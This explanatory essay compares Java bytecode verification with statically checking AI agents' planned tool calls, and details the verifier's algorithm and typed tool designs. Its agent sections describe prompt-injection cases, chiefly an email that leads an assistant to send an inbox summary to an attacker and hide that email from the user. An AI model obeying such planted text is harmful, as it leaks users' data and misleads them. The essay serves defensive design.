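# Java Bytecode Verification as a Model for Checking AI Agents' Actions Before Execution

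## Checking Java code before it runs, and the case for checking agents' actions

Java bytecode verification is a check that the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs, performs on a program before running it. Sun Microsystems introduced the check in the mid-1990s, when web browsers began to download small programs from web servers and run them on the visitor's computer. Thirty years later, a related problem has arisen with AI agents, which let a language model take actions such as reading files, sending emails or moving money. Several researchers have proposed a related solution, in which the model writes out its actions as a program and a separate checker examines that program before any of it runs.

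### Programs from strangers

Sun first designed Java for networked consumer devices. Compiled programs therefore had to travel over networks, work on any machine and come with some assurance that they were safe, according to *Chapter 1. Introduction* of Oracle's Java virtual machine specification. The web made these properties much more useful. Sun's HotJava browser could run programs embedded in web pages, and Race (2025) recalls in *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* that these "applets" soon accounted for most uses of Java.

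Visitors to a web page received its applet without installing it or agreeing to it. According to Leroy's *Java bytecode verification* (2003), a malicious applet on an unprotected computer could wipe the disk, register a bank transfer through home-banking software, send personal information over the network, or tamper with other programs.

Java's compiler, which translates source code into runnable form, already rejected programs that misused their data. This gave browsers little protection, as Yellin explains in *Low Level Security in Java* (1995), because they download compiled files without the source. They cannot tell whether a file came from a trustworthy compiler or whether an attacker built it by hand or with a "hostile" compiler. Even a correctly compiled file can stop working safely if a library it uses later changes and the file's calls no longer match it. Whoever runs the code therefore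 has to check it again on arrival.

### Bytecode and the sandbox

The code arrives as bytecode, the instructions of the Java virtual machine. There are about 200 of them. Most take their inputs from the top of a stack of values and put the result back there, and most expect values of a particular type. For example, `iadd` takes two integers off the stack and pushes their sum, while `getfield` takes a reference to an object and pushes the contents of one of its fields. Values need not be marked with their type, so `getfield` treats whatever is on top of the stack as an object reference. If a program could put an integer of its choosing there, it could read memory it should not have access to.

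Java's answer was to run applets in a "sandbox", a layer between the program and the machine. Leroy divides its security into three parts:

1. The virtual machine works with safe abstractions. A program handles object references and never sees raw memory addresses.
2. A controlled library stands between the program and the outside world. An applet can reach a file or the network only by calling library methods, which check its permissions first.
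3. The verifier examines the bytecode when the virtual machine loads it, and refuses code that could get around the abstractions or the library by forging a reference, say, or by jumping into the middle of a library method, past the permission check.

Java's library decided whether an applet could read a given file, in particular through a component called the Security Manager, which kept applets away from local files and let them connect only to the server they came from. The verifier did not make these decisions. It ensured that a program could not bypass the permission checks, and neither the verifier nor the checks were of much use without the other.

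Early implementations fell well short of the design. Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) found many security flaws in HotJava and Netscape's browser. They blamed programming mistakes, unforeseen interactions between browser features, differences between what the Java language and bytecode allow, and weaknesses in the design itself.

Applets have since died out. Race reports that version 24 of Java's development kit (JDK) permanently disabled the Security Manager, and that JDK 26 (March 2026) removed the applet library. The end of applets was one reason for retiring the Security Manager, and OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), which proposed doing so, gives others that bear on agents. Developers had to grant every permission an application needed, found this impractical, and often granted all permissions. Some permissions also let code carry out a series of safe operations whose combined effect was unsafe.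 The constraints on bytecode are still in the Java 25 specification. The sandbox's narrow checks on types have therefore outlasted its controls on permissions, but most worries about agents concern what they should be permitted to do.

### Static checks, soundness and false rejection

The verifier checks a program statically, which means it examines the code before the program runs and covers every path the program could take. A run-time check looks at actual values when an operation happens. Leroy lists five conditions that the verifier establishes statically: every instruction gets arguments of the right types, the stack never overflows or runs empty, jumps land on real instructions inside the same method, no register (a numbered slot for a local value) is read before a value is stored in it, and no object is used before it is initialized.

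A virtual machine could instead test all of this at run time, before each instruction, a design researchers call a "defensive" machine. It would be slow, because a loop that runs a million times would repeat the same tests a million times. Verification checks the code once, before it runs. But some properties depend on values known only when the program runs, such as whether a position in an array is within the array's length, so Java checks these at run time.

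Speed was the main argument for static checking in Java. For agents, the timing of the check matters more than its speed, because a run-time check stops a program partway through, after its earlier steps have taken effect. If the check stops an agent at the sixth of ten emails, the agent has already sent five.

No static check can decide for every possible program whether it will respect the type rules. Coglio (2003), in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification*, explains the consequence with three nested sets of programs. The largest contains all programs that would respect the rules, the next contains those the verifier accepts, and the smallest contains those that Java compilers produce. A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that breaks the rule it enforces, so a sound verifier accepts nothing outside the largest set. A program in the largest set that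 the verifier rejects is a false rejection. For instance, Java's verifier rejects any method in which the stack could have different heights at the same instruction depending on the path taken to it, although Coglio points out that type safety does not require equal heights.

Yellin called the verifier "extremely conservative", but Java programmers seldom notice because compilers generate only code that the verifier accepts. Coglio describes the definition of that accepted set as a contract with compiler developers. No such contract exists with a language model by default. Someone has to design the language in which the model writes, and a poor design could make the checker reject much legitimate work. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) notes that a verifier for agents' actions is safe but useless if it refuses everything, and prevents nothing if it admits everything.

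### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, which are outside functions, each with a name, a description and a set of arguments. When the model outputs a tool call, which is a request to run one of these functions with given arguments, ordinary application code runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then produces another call or a final answer. OpenAI released an interface of this kind in June 2023, according to AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a talk by the computer scientist Erik Meijer. Meijer objects that a string of destructive calls can still end in an acceptable final answer.

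The model chooses each call based on all the text in its input, which includes the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier calls. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that models enforce no boundary between instructions and data in that text. They predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it. In prompt injection, an outsider exploits this by placing text in data the agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction.

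*Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) describes an attack on an email assistant. The assistant has the tools `fetch_mail`, which returns the contents of the inbox, `summarize`, which condenses them, and `send_email`, which sends text to a given address. (Meijer's first version has no separate tool for summarizing.) The user, Michelle, asks for a summary of her emails. One of them is from an attacker, who claims that legal compliance requires an external backup of the mailbox and tells the assistant to send a summary to an outside address without asking for confirmation or mentioning the matter. The assistant fetches the mail, sends the summary to the attacker, and then shows Michelle a list that leaves out the attacker's email. Every call in this sequence is well formed, including the call to `send_email`, which received a valid address and valid text.

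Attackers already write such emails. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports on a campaign that the security firm Barracuda analyzed. The emails contained an ordinary lure for the human reader and hidden text for the assistant that summarizes the inbox. The hidden text could get the assistant to present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how common the campaign was. The attack works through the summary itself, with no extra tool call, so a check on calls alone would miss it.

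Models have become much harder to fool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports success rates against the later Claude Opus 5 of zero across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of these attacks.

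This progress weakens the case for a separate checker but doesn't remove it. An attacker who can email a hundred thousand mailboxes for free may be content with a 2% success rate, and a measured rate covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Agents can also take bad actions without an attacker. Meijer opened his talk with a coding agent that had blanked one of his source files during routine work.

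### The comparison with Java

Developers already have simpler safeguards. They can log every call and read the logs afterwards, but by then the damage may be done. They can ask the user to approve each call, but *L3M* (2026), which presents a system for running code that agents write, cites an approval rate of about 93% for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of those requests may well have been fine, but a person who approves them that often is probably not reading closely. Developers can also install a run-time monitor that blocks forbidden calls.

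Meijer argues that a monitor acts too late, since by then the assistant has already retrieved private mail. His own example does not support this very well. Michelle asked for her mail to be read, and a monitor that stopped `send_email` before it ran would have prevented the leak. The argument is stronger when earlier steps cannot be undone, as with the five emails already sent.

Meijer's alternative is to have the model write its plan as a complete program of tool calls before making any of them, and to run the program only if a checker finds that it obeys a stated policy. For Michelle's assistant, the policy might forbid any flow of data from `fetch_mail` into the body of a `send_email` addressed outside her company. Meijer presents the scheme as an extension of bytecode verification in Java and in .NET, Microsoft's comparable platform, with the model in place of the untrusted compiler.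 A browser could not tell whether bytecode came from an honest compiler or a hostile one, so the verifier checked the bytecode itself.

The idea has sources besides Java. In his 2026 talk, Meijer credits proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program's producer supplies a proof of its safety and the recipient checks the proof. *L3M* also places its work in that line of research. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) lists static analysis as one of four ways to verify an agent's plan, along with model checking (a search through the states a plan could reach), theorem proving and using another language model as a judge.

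Meijer draws a second comparison, with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this by keeping commands and data strictly separate, and Meijer wants the same separation for agents. David C considers the comparison dangerous because a language model can't enforce that separation as a database can. Their positions are closer than this suggests, since Meijer puts the separation outside the model, in the plan, and David C recommends deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do. But David C's warning still applies wherever a model reads untrusted text while the plan runs, as in the `summarize` step, where Meijer falls back on conventional filters.

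Whether the Java comparison holds depends on four questions.

Java bytecode has a closed set of about 200 instructions, each with declared types. An agent may have three tools or three hundred, and a single tool that runs any command can do almost anything, even though its only argument is a piece of text.

An applet's bytecode can be examined before it runs, but an agent usually has no complete program to check in advance because it picks each call after seeing the last result. For example, if Michelle asks her assistant to do whatever her accountant's latest email requests, nobody can write out the full plan before opening that email.

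Checking types mattered in Java because type errors in bytecode would have let an attacker past every other protection in the sandbox. The leak of Michelle's mail involved no type error, so a useful checker for agents also has to look at other properties, such as where data came from and where it is going.

Leroy warns that any bug that lets the verifier accept ill-typed code can open the way to an attack. Checking an agent's plan likewise relies on a correct checker, and also on a policy that matches its author's intent and on trustworthy tools. If the code behind `fetch_mail` secretly forwarded each message to a stranger, a plan that called it would still pass the check.

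## How the Java verifier checks a method

A Java program consists of classes, which group data fields with the methods (procedures) that work on them. The verifier takes one method at a time and tries to show that it cannot break the type rules, whatever values it receives. It runs the method on types instead of values, because even a method that takes a single integer has about four billion possible inputs. An integer plus an integer is always an integer, so one step on types covers every addition an instruction could perform. James Gosling and Frank Yellin devised the algorithm at Sun, and according to Leroy almost every verifier in 2003 used it.

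### Running a method on types

A running method keeps intermediate results on an operand stack and its parameters and local variables in registers numbered from 0. `iload 0` copies the integer in register 0 to the top of the stack, and `istore 0` moves the integer on top of the stack into register 0. Each method declares in advance how many registers it needs and how high its stack can grow.

During verification, an abstract interpreter steps through the same instructions as the machine, but its stack and registers contain types instead of values. The types include `int`, the names of classes, `null` for the empty reference, and ⊤ ("top") for a register that could contain anything or nothing. No instruction may load a register of type ⊤. The types are also ordered, and `D <: C` means that a D can be used wherever the program needs a C, usually because D is a subclass of C and so has all of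 C's fields and methods.

Leroy writes each instruction as a transition from a state (S, R) to a new state. S is the stack of types with the top first, so `int.S` is a stack with an `int` on top and S below it. R gives the type of each register. The table gives four of the rules and shows only the stack, because none of these instructions changes R.

| Instruction | Stack before | Stack after | Conditions |
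|---|---|---|---|
| `iadd` | int.int.S | int.S | none |
| `iload n` | S | int.S | n is at least 0 and below Mreg; R(n) is int; S is lower than Mstack |
| `getfield C.f.τ` | τ′.S | τ.S | τ′ <: C |
| `invokevirtual C.m.σ` | τ′n … τ′1.τ′.S | τ.S | σ is τ(τ1, …, τn); τ′ <: C; every τ′i <: τi; the new stack is no higher than Mstack |

`iadd` needs two integers on top of the stack and replaces them with one. `iload n` needs an integer in register n, where n is less than Mreg, the declared number of registers. It also needs room on the stack, so the stack's height must be below Mstack, the declared maximum. `getfield` reads a field f of type τ from an object of class C, so the type on top of the stack must be C or a subclass of C.

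`invokevirtual` calls the method m on an object of class C. The method's signature σ lists the types of its parameters, τ1 to τn, and of its result, τ. Before the call, the stack must contain the object with the arguments above it, the last one on top. Each argument must have the declared type or a more specific one. The call replaces the object and arguments with a result of type τ.

The verifier has no separate rules for errors. If the current state does not fit an instruction's rule, the interpreter has no transition to make and the verifier rejects the method. For example, `getfield` has no transition when an `int` is on top of the stack, which is how the verifier stops a program from using an integer as an object reference.

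The rules must also match what the real machine does. If the abstract interpreter can take a step from some state, a defensive machine, which tests everything at run time, must be able to take the same step from any values of the types in that state without a type error, and the resulting values must match the interpreter's resulting types. Researchers have proved this for models of the Java machine. If a method has no branches, the verifier then only has to apply the rules to each instruction in order.

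### Branches and loops

When branches meet at an instruction, a register or stack position may hold a different type depending on which branch ran. The verifier combines the types by taking their least upper bound, the most specific type that covers both. For example, if D and E are subclasses of C, and one branch puts a D in register 0 while the other puts an E there, register 0 has type C after the branches meet. If one branch left an integer and the other an object, only ⊤ covers both, and the method cannot read the register until it stores a new value there. The verifier combines stacks position by position in the same way, but it rejects the method if the stacks have different heights, because they have no least upper bound.

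Leroy states the whole task as a set of equations. Write in(p) for the state before the instruction at position p, and out(p) for the state after it:

```
instr(p) : in(p) → out(p)
in(p) = lub { out(q) | q is a predecessor of p }
in(0) = (ε, (P0, …, Pn−1, ⊤, …, ⊤))
```

The first line applies the instruction's rule, and the second takes the least upper bound over all instructions that can lead to p. The last line describes the start of the method, when the stack is empty (ε), the first registers hold the parameters, and the others hold nothing usable.

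A loop makes these equations circular, because the state at the top of the loop depends on the state at the bottom. The verifier solves them with a worklist, a list of instructions it still has to examine:

1. Record the starting state for instruction 0 and put that instruction on the worklist.
2. Take an instruction p off the list and apply its rule to in(p). If there is no transition, reject the method.
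3. For each instruction q that could run next, replace in(q) with the least upper bound of in(q) and out(p). If q has no state yet, just record out(p). If the least upper bound does not exist, reject the method.
4. If in(q) changed, put q on the list.
5. Go back to step 2 until the list is empty, then accept the method.

The procedure always ends. An instruction goes back on the list only after a recorded state changes, and a state can change only by becoming more general. A register might go from D to C, from C to `Object` (the class above all others) and then to ⊤, after which it can't change again. Each register or stack slot can change only a finite number of times, and a method has finitely many instructions, registers and stack slots, so the list eventually empties.

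Pascal Brisset and Alessandro Coglio independently proposed an algorithm that keeps the state from each path separate, rather than combining states and possibly losing useful information. The number of states can double with every branch, so twenty branches in a row could produce about a million. Leroy proves that, for ordinary code, the two approaches accept the same methods unless the stack heights differ, because an instruction that can run from each of two states can also run from their least upper bound.

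Both approaches reject some harmless programs because neither tracks values. For example, a method might store an integer in register 1 only if a certain flag is set, and later read register 1 only if the same flag is set. This method never reads an empty register when it runs, but the verifier rejects it because it follows both branches of each test and finds a path that reads the register while it is still empty.

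The algorithm also requires every pair of types to have a least upper bound, and Java's interfaces break this requirement. An interface is a list of methods that a class can declare it provides. If two classes both provide interfaces I and J, then I and J each cover both classes and neither is more specific than the other, so the classes have no least upper bound. Researchers have proposed using sets of types, or adding extra types to fill the gaps. Sun's verifier keeps the ordering simple by treating every interface as `Object`. This gives up part of the static check, so the machine checks at run time, at each call through an interface, that the object provides that interface.

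### The factorial method, step by step

Leroy's example is a method that computes the factorial of n. It starts with a result of 1, multiplies the result by n, lowers n by one, and repeats this until n reaches zero. Register 0 holds n and register 1 holds the result. The method declares two registers and a stack of at most two values. The table gives the state that the verifier records before each instruction. (The numbers are positions in the code, and some instructions take up more than one.)

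| Position | Instruction | What it does | Stack before | Registers 0 and 1 before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `iconst_1` | push the number 1 | empty | int, ⊤ |
| 1 | `istore_1` | move it to register 1 | int | int, ⊤ |
| 2 | `iload_0` | push n | empty | int, int |
| 3 | `ifle 14` | if n is zero or less, go to 14 | int | int, int |
| 6 | `iload_1` | push the result | empty | int, int |
| 7 | `iload_0` | push n | int | int, int |
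| 8 | `imul` | multiply them | int, int | int, int |
| 9 | `istore_1` | store the new result | int | int, int |
| 10 | `iinc 0, -1` | lower n by one | empty | int, int |
| 11 | `goto 2` | go back to 2 | empty | int, int |
| 14 | `iload_1` | push the result | empty | int, int |
| 15 | `ireturn` | return it | int | int, int |

At the start, register 0 contains the parameter, an `int`, and register 1 is ⊤. The instruction at 1 puts an integer in register 1, so at 2 the stack is empty and both registers contain integers. The test at 3 pops n off the stack and has two successors, 6 and 14, so the verifier adds both to the worklist.

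The verifier then works through the body of the loop. At 11 the method jumps back to 2, which already has a recorded state. The state arriving from 11 is identical, so the least upper bound changes nothing and 2 does not go back on the list. The verifier then checks the ending at 14 and 15, where the integer on top of the stack matches the method's declared return type. The list is now empty, and the verifier accepts the method after examining each of the twelve instructions once. The result holds for every n, however many times the loop would run.

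If the `istore_1` at position 9 is replaced with `ineg`, which flips the sign of the integer on top of the stack and leaves it there, every instruction in the loop still has the types it needs on the first pass. But the jump at 11 now arrives at 2 with one integer on the stack, while the recorded state for 2 has an empty stack. The two states have no least upper bound, so the verifier rejects the method.

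A few quick tests could easily have missed this fault. When n is 0 or 1, the altered method runs normally and returns 1, the correct factorial. When n is 2, the leftover value is still on the stack during the second pass through the loop, so the instruction at 7 pushes a third value onto a stack with room for two.

### One method at a time

When the abstract interpreter reaches a call, it uses only the called method's signature and does not analyze its body. Under the `invokevirtual` rule, if the arguments fit the declared parameters, the result has the declared type. The verifier checks each method on the assumption that all the others are well typed.

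The verifier can safely assume that every call matches its signature when it checks a method, even one that calls itself. Suppose a program whose methods have all passed commits a type error, and consider the first such error. Until then, every call has received arguments and returned results that match its signature. The verifier checked the offending method under that assumption and found no possible error, so this first error cannot occur.

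The verifier checks each call against the called method's signature, so it can examine a class without analyzing the bodies of all the methods it calls, and the work does not multiply as calls nest. But a signature gives little information about what a method does. If one method doubles a number and another deletes the file with that number, and both take and return an integer, the verifier treats calls to them the same way.

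### Rules about order

Creating an object takes two steps in bytecode. The instruction `new C` makes an object of class C whose fields all contain zero or null. A call to one of the class's constructors then gives the fields proper values. Between the two steps, the program may not read the object's fields, call its ordinary methods or store it in another object. This rule protects whatever the constructor is supposed to establish, for instance that a date object contains a real date. Leroy points out that type safety does not depend on the rule, since zero and null are valid values for those fields.

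The verifier uses types to enforce the rule that a program must call a new object's constructor before using the object. An object that `new C` creates at position p gets the special type Cp, for "an uninitialized C from position p". Ordinary instructions that use objects have no transition for this type, but a constructor call does. After the call, the verifier changes every remaining Cp in the state to C, because compiled code normally copies the reference before calling the constructor. The call uses up one copy and returns nothing, and the program continues with the other.

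Leroy shows this for the expression `new C(new C(null))`, which creates one object and passes it to the constructor of another. Here the top of the stack is on the right:

| Position | Instruction | What it does | Stack of types afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `new C` | create the outer object | C0 |
| 3 | `dup` | copy the reference to it | C0, C0 |
| 4 | `new C` | create the inner object | C0, C0, C4 |
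| 7 | `dup` | copy the reference to it | C0, C0, C4, C4 |
| 8 | `aconst_null` | push null as the inner constructor's argument | C0, C0, C4, C4, null |
| 9 | `invokespecial` | call the inner object's constructor | C0, C0, C |
| 12 | `invokespecial` | call the outer object's constructor | C |

The call at 9 initializes only the inner object, and the outer one keeps the type C0 until the call at 12.

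Identifying objects by position works only if at most one object from each position is uninitialized at a time. In a loop, `new` could create a second object before the program has initialized the first. Both would have type Cp, so initializing one would make the other appear initialized too. The OpenJDK (2025) specification text, last revised in July 2026, therefore makes `new` illegal if an uninitialized object from the same position is still on the stack. If one is in a register, that register becomes ⊤ and the program can no longer use the object. The same happens to an object whose constructor fails partway, so the program cannot try to initialize it again.

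A rule that an agent must get the user's approval before sending a payment would have the same form. An unapproved payment would have a type that the sending tool does not accept, and only the approval step could change that type.

### Certificates

Java also had to run on smart cards. When Leroy wrote, a typical card had one or two kilobytes of working memory and a processor about a thousand times slower than a personal computer's. The worklist procedure stores a state for every jump target, which took too much memory for such a card.

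In 1998 Eva Rose and Kristoffer Rose proposed dividing the work between the code's producer and the card. The producer computes the types at every jump target and sends them with the code as a certificate. The card then checks, in a single pass through the code, that the certificate solves the equations. The card does not have to trust the producer, because it compares the certificate with the types it has worked out itself wherever paths meet, and rejects the program if the certificate is false.

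Certificates made verification only modestly faster, since the full algorithm usually examines each instruction no more than twice. The bigger gain was in memory, because a card only reads the certificate and can therefore keep it in permanent memory, which is larger than working memory but 1,000 to 10,000 times slower to write to. However, certificates were about half the size of the code.

Leroy built a verifier for smart cards that avoids certificates. It accepts only code in which each register keeps the same type throughout the method and the stack is empty at every jump. Much legitimate bytecode breaks these rules, so a program outside the card first rewrites it into the accepted form, which makes typical code less than 2% larger. The card can no longer check statically that a method stores a value in a register before reading it, so it fills the registers with a safe value when the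 method starts.

Rose and Rose took their inspiration from Necula and Lee's proof-carrying code, which Meijer also credits for his scheme for agents. Both rely on the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In Java, the "proof" is only a list of types, which compilers can produce automatically.

The idea has since spread from smart cards to Java in general. A compiled method now comes with a table called the StackMapTable, which must have an entry, or frame, for every jump target and every exception handler (code that runs after an error). According to OpenJDK, the checker carries a state forward from instruction to instruction. When it reaches a frame, its current state must fit the frame's types, and it continues with those types. At a jump, the current state must fit the frame at the destination. After an unconditional jump such as `goto`, the next instruction must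 have a frame, because there is no state to carry forward.

The factorial method needs two frames, at positions 2 and 14. Both describe an empty stack and two integers in local variables. The format records only how a frame differs from the one before it, so the two frames take up five bytes.

Oracle's *Chapter 4. The class File Format* still includes the older algorithm alongside the newer one. Java 26 accepts compiled files from version 45 of the format, which predates the StackMapTable introduced in version 50.

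### Adding a new property

In 2003, Leroy considered it largely an open question whether bytecode verification could go beyond basic type safety and initialization. Strict field initialization, proposed in JEP 539, is a change now under way that extends the initialization rules. nipafx's *Java 28* (2026), a presentation from Oracle's Java team, lists it among the features already integrated into JDK 28, which is due in March 2027. It is a preview feature, so users have to switch it on.

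*Strict Field Initialization in the JVM (Preview)* (Smith, 2025) addresses the problem that a program can read a field before giving it a proper value. In its example, a program's log messages should start with the number of the running process. Two classes depend on each other while starting up, so one reads the number too early, and every message starts with `App[0]`. This happens even though the field is declared `final`, meaning that its value should never appear to change. Under the proposal, a compiler can mark a field as strict, and the JVM then guarantees that no code reads the field before it has a value.

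For fields that belong to individual objects, the verifier enforces this by adding a list of unset fields to the state it tracks:

- When a constructor starts, the list contains all the strict fields that its class declares.
- Each instruction that assigns a value to one of these fields removes it from the list.
- When the constructor calls the constructor of the class above it, the list must be empty.

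The check comes at that call because the verifier prevents any other code from using the object until then. After the call, a constructor may pass the unfinished object to any other code.

Where two paths meet, a field counts as set only if both paths have set it. The verifier rejects a constructor that assigns a strict field `width` only when its argument is positive, even if the program never passes zero or a negative number. It accepts the constructor if `width` is assigned in that case too. The StackMapTable gets a new kind of frame that can list the unset fields at a jump target.

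The verifier otherwise works as before, making one pass, applying a rule to each instruction and comparing states where paths meet. Lists of unset fields, like labels that record where data came from, can be ordered and combined much as types can.

The Java virtual machine checks static fields, which belong to a class as a whole, at run time. Setting up one class can trigger code in another, as in the logging example, so the order of events cannot be worked out from any single method. The machine therefore tracks these fields and raises an error if code reads one before it has been set.

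Smith's proposal also makes Java's standard mechanism for restoring saved objects reject most classes that have strict fields, because the mechanism can create objects without running their constructors. Java's designers accept this restriction because new features depend on the stricter rule's guarantee. According to InfoQ (2026), JEP 539 enforces the construction rules for one of these features, value objects, which have no identity apart from their contents.

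### Proofs about the verifier

The verifier can be trusted only if its rules and algorithm are correct. In *Verified Bytecode Verifiers*, Klein and Nipkow (2003) wrote a working verifier for a significant part of the Java virtual machine and proved it correct using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They first proved that the worklist procedure produces a correct verifier for any system of types and rules that meets certain conditions. Then they showed that Java's types meet those conditions, and extended the system to cover object initialization. Leroy reports that they also proved the one-pass check with certificates sound and complete.

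To use the general theorem for a property other than Java's types, a designer only has to show that the property meets the theorem's conditions. But the proofs apply to Klein and Nipkow's own verifier and their model of the machine, not to the verifiers that companies ship, which may contain mistakes.

Stephen Freund and John Mitchell found one such mistake in Sun's verifier through formal work on subroutines, pieces of code that several places in a method can share. A `new` instruction inside a subroutine could create several uninitialized objects with the same type, and when the program initialized one of them, the verifier treated all of them as initialized.

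Subroutines caused other problems too. They need only two kinds of instruction, one to jump in and one to return, but the return address is stored in a register, so it is hard to tell from the code where a subroutine will return. The basic algorithm also loses too much information when it combines the states of all a subroutine's callers. If register 0 is empty at one call and contains an integer at another, the algorithm marks it as unusable after both calls, even if the subroutine never touches it. Java compilers produced such code for `try … finally`, an ordinary language feature, so verifiers had to accept it. Much of Leroy's survey covers the special algorithms that researchers designed to verify subroutines. A single awkward feature could likewise make a language designed for agents much harder to check.

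### What verification leaves unchecked

The verifier does not check that a method does what its author intended. Replacing `imul` with `iadd` in the factorial method leaves the types unchanged, so the method still passes, but for n = 5 it returns 16 instead of 120. The method also passes if `iinc` lowers n by 0 instead of 1, but then it never finishes for any positive n.

Java checks several other safety properties at run time. Array indices need run-time checks because the type `int` includes all integers, not just those within the array's bounds. The verifier also accepts null references, because it treats `null` as a subtype of every class. A method can push `null` and then try to read a field from it, and the machine raises an error when that instruction runs. The library's permission checks handle access control.

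Neither the verifier nor these run-time checks limit how long a program runs or how much memory it uses. Leroy names limits on both as properties that future verifiers might establish. Memory use mattered especially on smart cards, which might be unable to reclaim memory that a program no longer needed.

Secrecy is even harder to check. Leroy considers it essentially impossible to determine at run time whether a program leaks confidential information that it is allowed to read. One reason is that a program can reveal a secret by not acting. If it sends a message only when the answer is yes, sending nothing reveals that the answer is no. Monitoring a single run does not show what the program would have done if the secret were different. Leroy points to type systems that track information flow statically, but Java's verifier does not include one.

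Verified code can therefore perform any input or output that the library allows. An applet with permission to read a file and contact its home server can send the file to that server using only instructions whose arguments have the right types.

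## Defining a typed set of actions for an agent

The Java verifier can check a method because every instruction in it comes from a fixed list, with declared inputs and outputs. An agent's list consists of its tools. This list differs between agents, and each agent's developer has to write it. A checker can enforce only the distinctions that the developer has put into the list's types.

### Schemas for tool calls

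Most agents already have types of a sort. Developers describe each tool in a JSON schema (JSON is a common text format for structured data), which gives the tool's arguments, the type of each, and which ones the model must supply. A schema for the `send_email` tool in Meijer's example could look like this:

```
{ "name": "send_email",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to":   { "type": "string" },
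      "body": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["to", "body"] } }
```

Before running a call, the application can compare it with the schema, much as the Java verifier compares the stack with an instruction's rule.

| Call to `send_email` | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| No recipient | rejected |
| The number 42 as the recipient | rejected |
| Recipient and body swapped | accepted, since both are text |
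| A summary of Michelle's inbox, sent to the attacker | accepted |

A stricter schema helps a little. It can require text formatted as an email address, which would catch the swapped arguments, or it can list the allowed values. A list works well for the cabin classes on a flight, because there are few of them and the developer knows them in advance, but it works for recipients only if Michelle always writes to the same few people. A schema also cannot express a rule that the body must not contain anything from the inbox, because it describes the arguments of one call and not where they came from.

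Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, adds a condition to the type of a call. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load, and its manifest lists the kinds of action it needs, such as reading files or using the network. The function that carries out tool calls then has this type:

```
dispatch : { e : Envelope | cap(e) ∈ M.caps } → Result
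```

Here e is a tool call, cap(e) is the kind of action it requests, and M.caps is the manifest's list. A type with a condition attached is called a refinement type. This one stops a skill that declares only file reading from sending email, even if a prompt injection takes over the model. But a skill that declares email can send it to anyone, because the condition covers only the kind of action. In practice, the dispatcher in Metere's released JavaScript code checks the condition at run time, when a call arrives, and raises an error if the condition isn't met.

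### Rules that match the text of commands

Many coding agents have a tool that takes text and runs it as a shell command. The tool's schema accepts any text, so developers often add rules that allow the command, block it or prompt the user, depending on which patterns it matches.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) raises two objections to such rules. Users usually have a policy about resources in mind, such as letting the agent change anything in a certain folder, but the rules apply to commands. Users therefore end up approving long lines of code that they can't easily judge. The rules are also brittle, because a shell offers many ways to write the same operation and whoever writes a rule has to foresee all of them. A command can also start another program, and the rule can't check what that program does.

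The verifier doesn't have this problem with bytecode, because `getfield` does the same thing wherever it appears. To be sound, a checker for shell commands would have to assume that any command it can't analyze might do anything. Metere takes this approach to the scripts inside a skill. If a script builds and runs new code, or starts a program the analysis has not covered, the analysis gives the script the effect ⊤, meaning "every effect", and the skill cannot reach the highest level of verification. This is safe but restrictive for a coding agent, which constantly starts other programs.

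### Trusted values and effect types in ELBA

Zhou and colleagues built ELBA, in which the model writes Haskell programs instead of shell commands. Haskell's types record effects. A function of type `Int -> Int` can only take an integer and return one. A function that reads a file or uses the network has a type marked `IO`, and any program with an `IO` step also has an `IO` type.

This is already enough to protect a simple agent. Zhou and colleagues describe a calculator on a public website, where the developer requires the model's program to have the type `Int`. A visitor asks the calculator to delete all the files on the server and then compute a factorial. If the model writes a program that does both, the deletion gives the whole program an `IO` type, so the compiler rejects it before any of it runs.

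Most agents need some effects, though. The paper's main example is an agent that searches for papers and writes a bibliography. Language models sometimes invent references, so the developer wants every entry to come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The agent gets a library of three functions:

| Function | What it needs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `dblpSearch` | search terms | returns the identifiers of matching papers |
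| `dblpFetchBib` | an identifier | returns that paper's entry, as a `Trusted Bib` |
| `appendToBibFile` | a `Trusted Bib` | adds the entry to the bibliography file |

If the model makes up an entry, its program cannot add it to the file. `appendToBibFile` accepts only a `Trusted Bib`, and the library hides the type's constructor, the function that wraps an ordinary entry as a trusted one. The program can therefore get a `Trusted Bib` only from `dblpFetchBib`, which fetches the entry from the database.

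The model might instead bypass the library and write the invented entry with `writeFile`, a standard Haskell function. The hidden constructor would not prevent this, but the effect type does. The library's functions have their own effect type, `BibIO`, and the developer requires the model's whole program to have the type `BibIO ()`, where the empty brackets mean that it returns no value. `writeFile` has an `IO` type, and the library gives the model no way to turn `IO` into `BibIO`, so the program does not compile. The policy still needs the hidden constructor, because with only the effect type, the model could pass an invented entry to `appendToBibFile`.

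Between these calls, the program can run any computation. For example, it can fetch twenty entries, compare their years and add the earliest. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with a simpler design in which a single tool fetches an entry and adds it to the file. That tool would be just as safe, but the model would have to read the entries itself to find the earliest.

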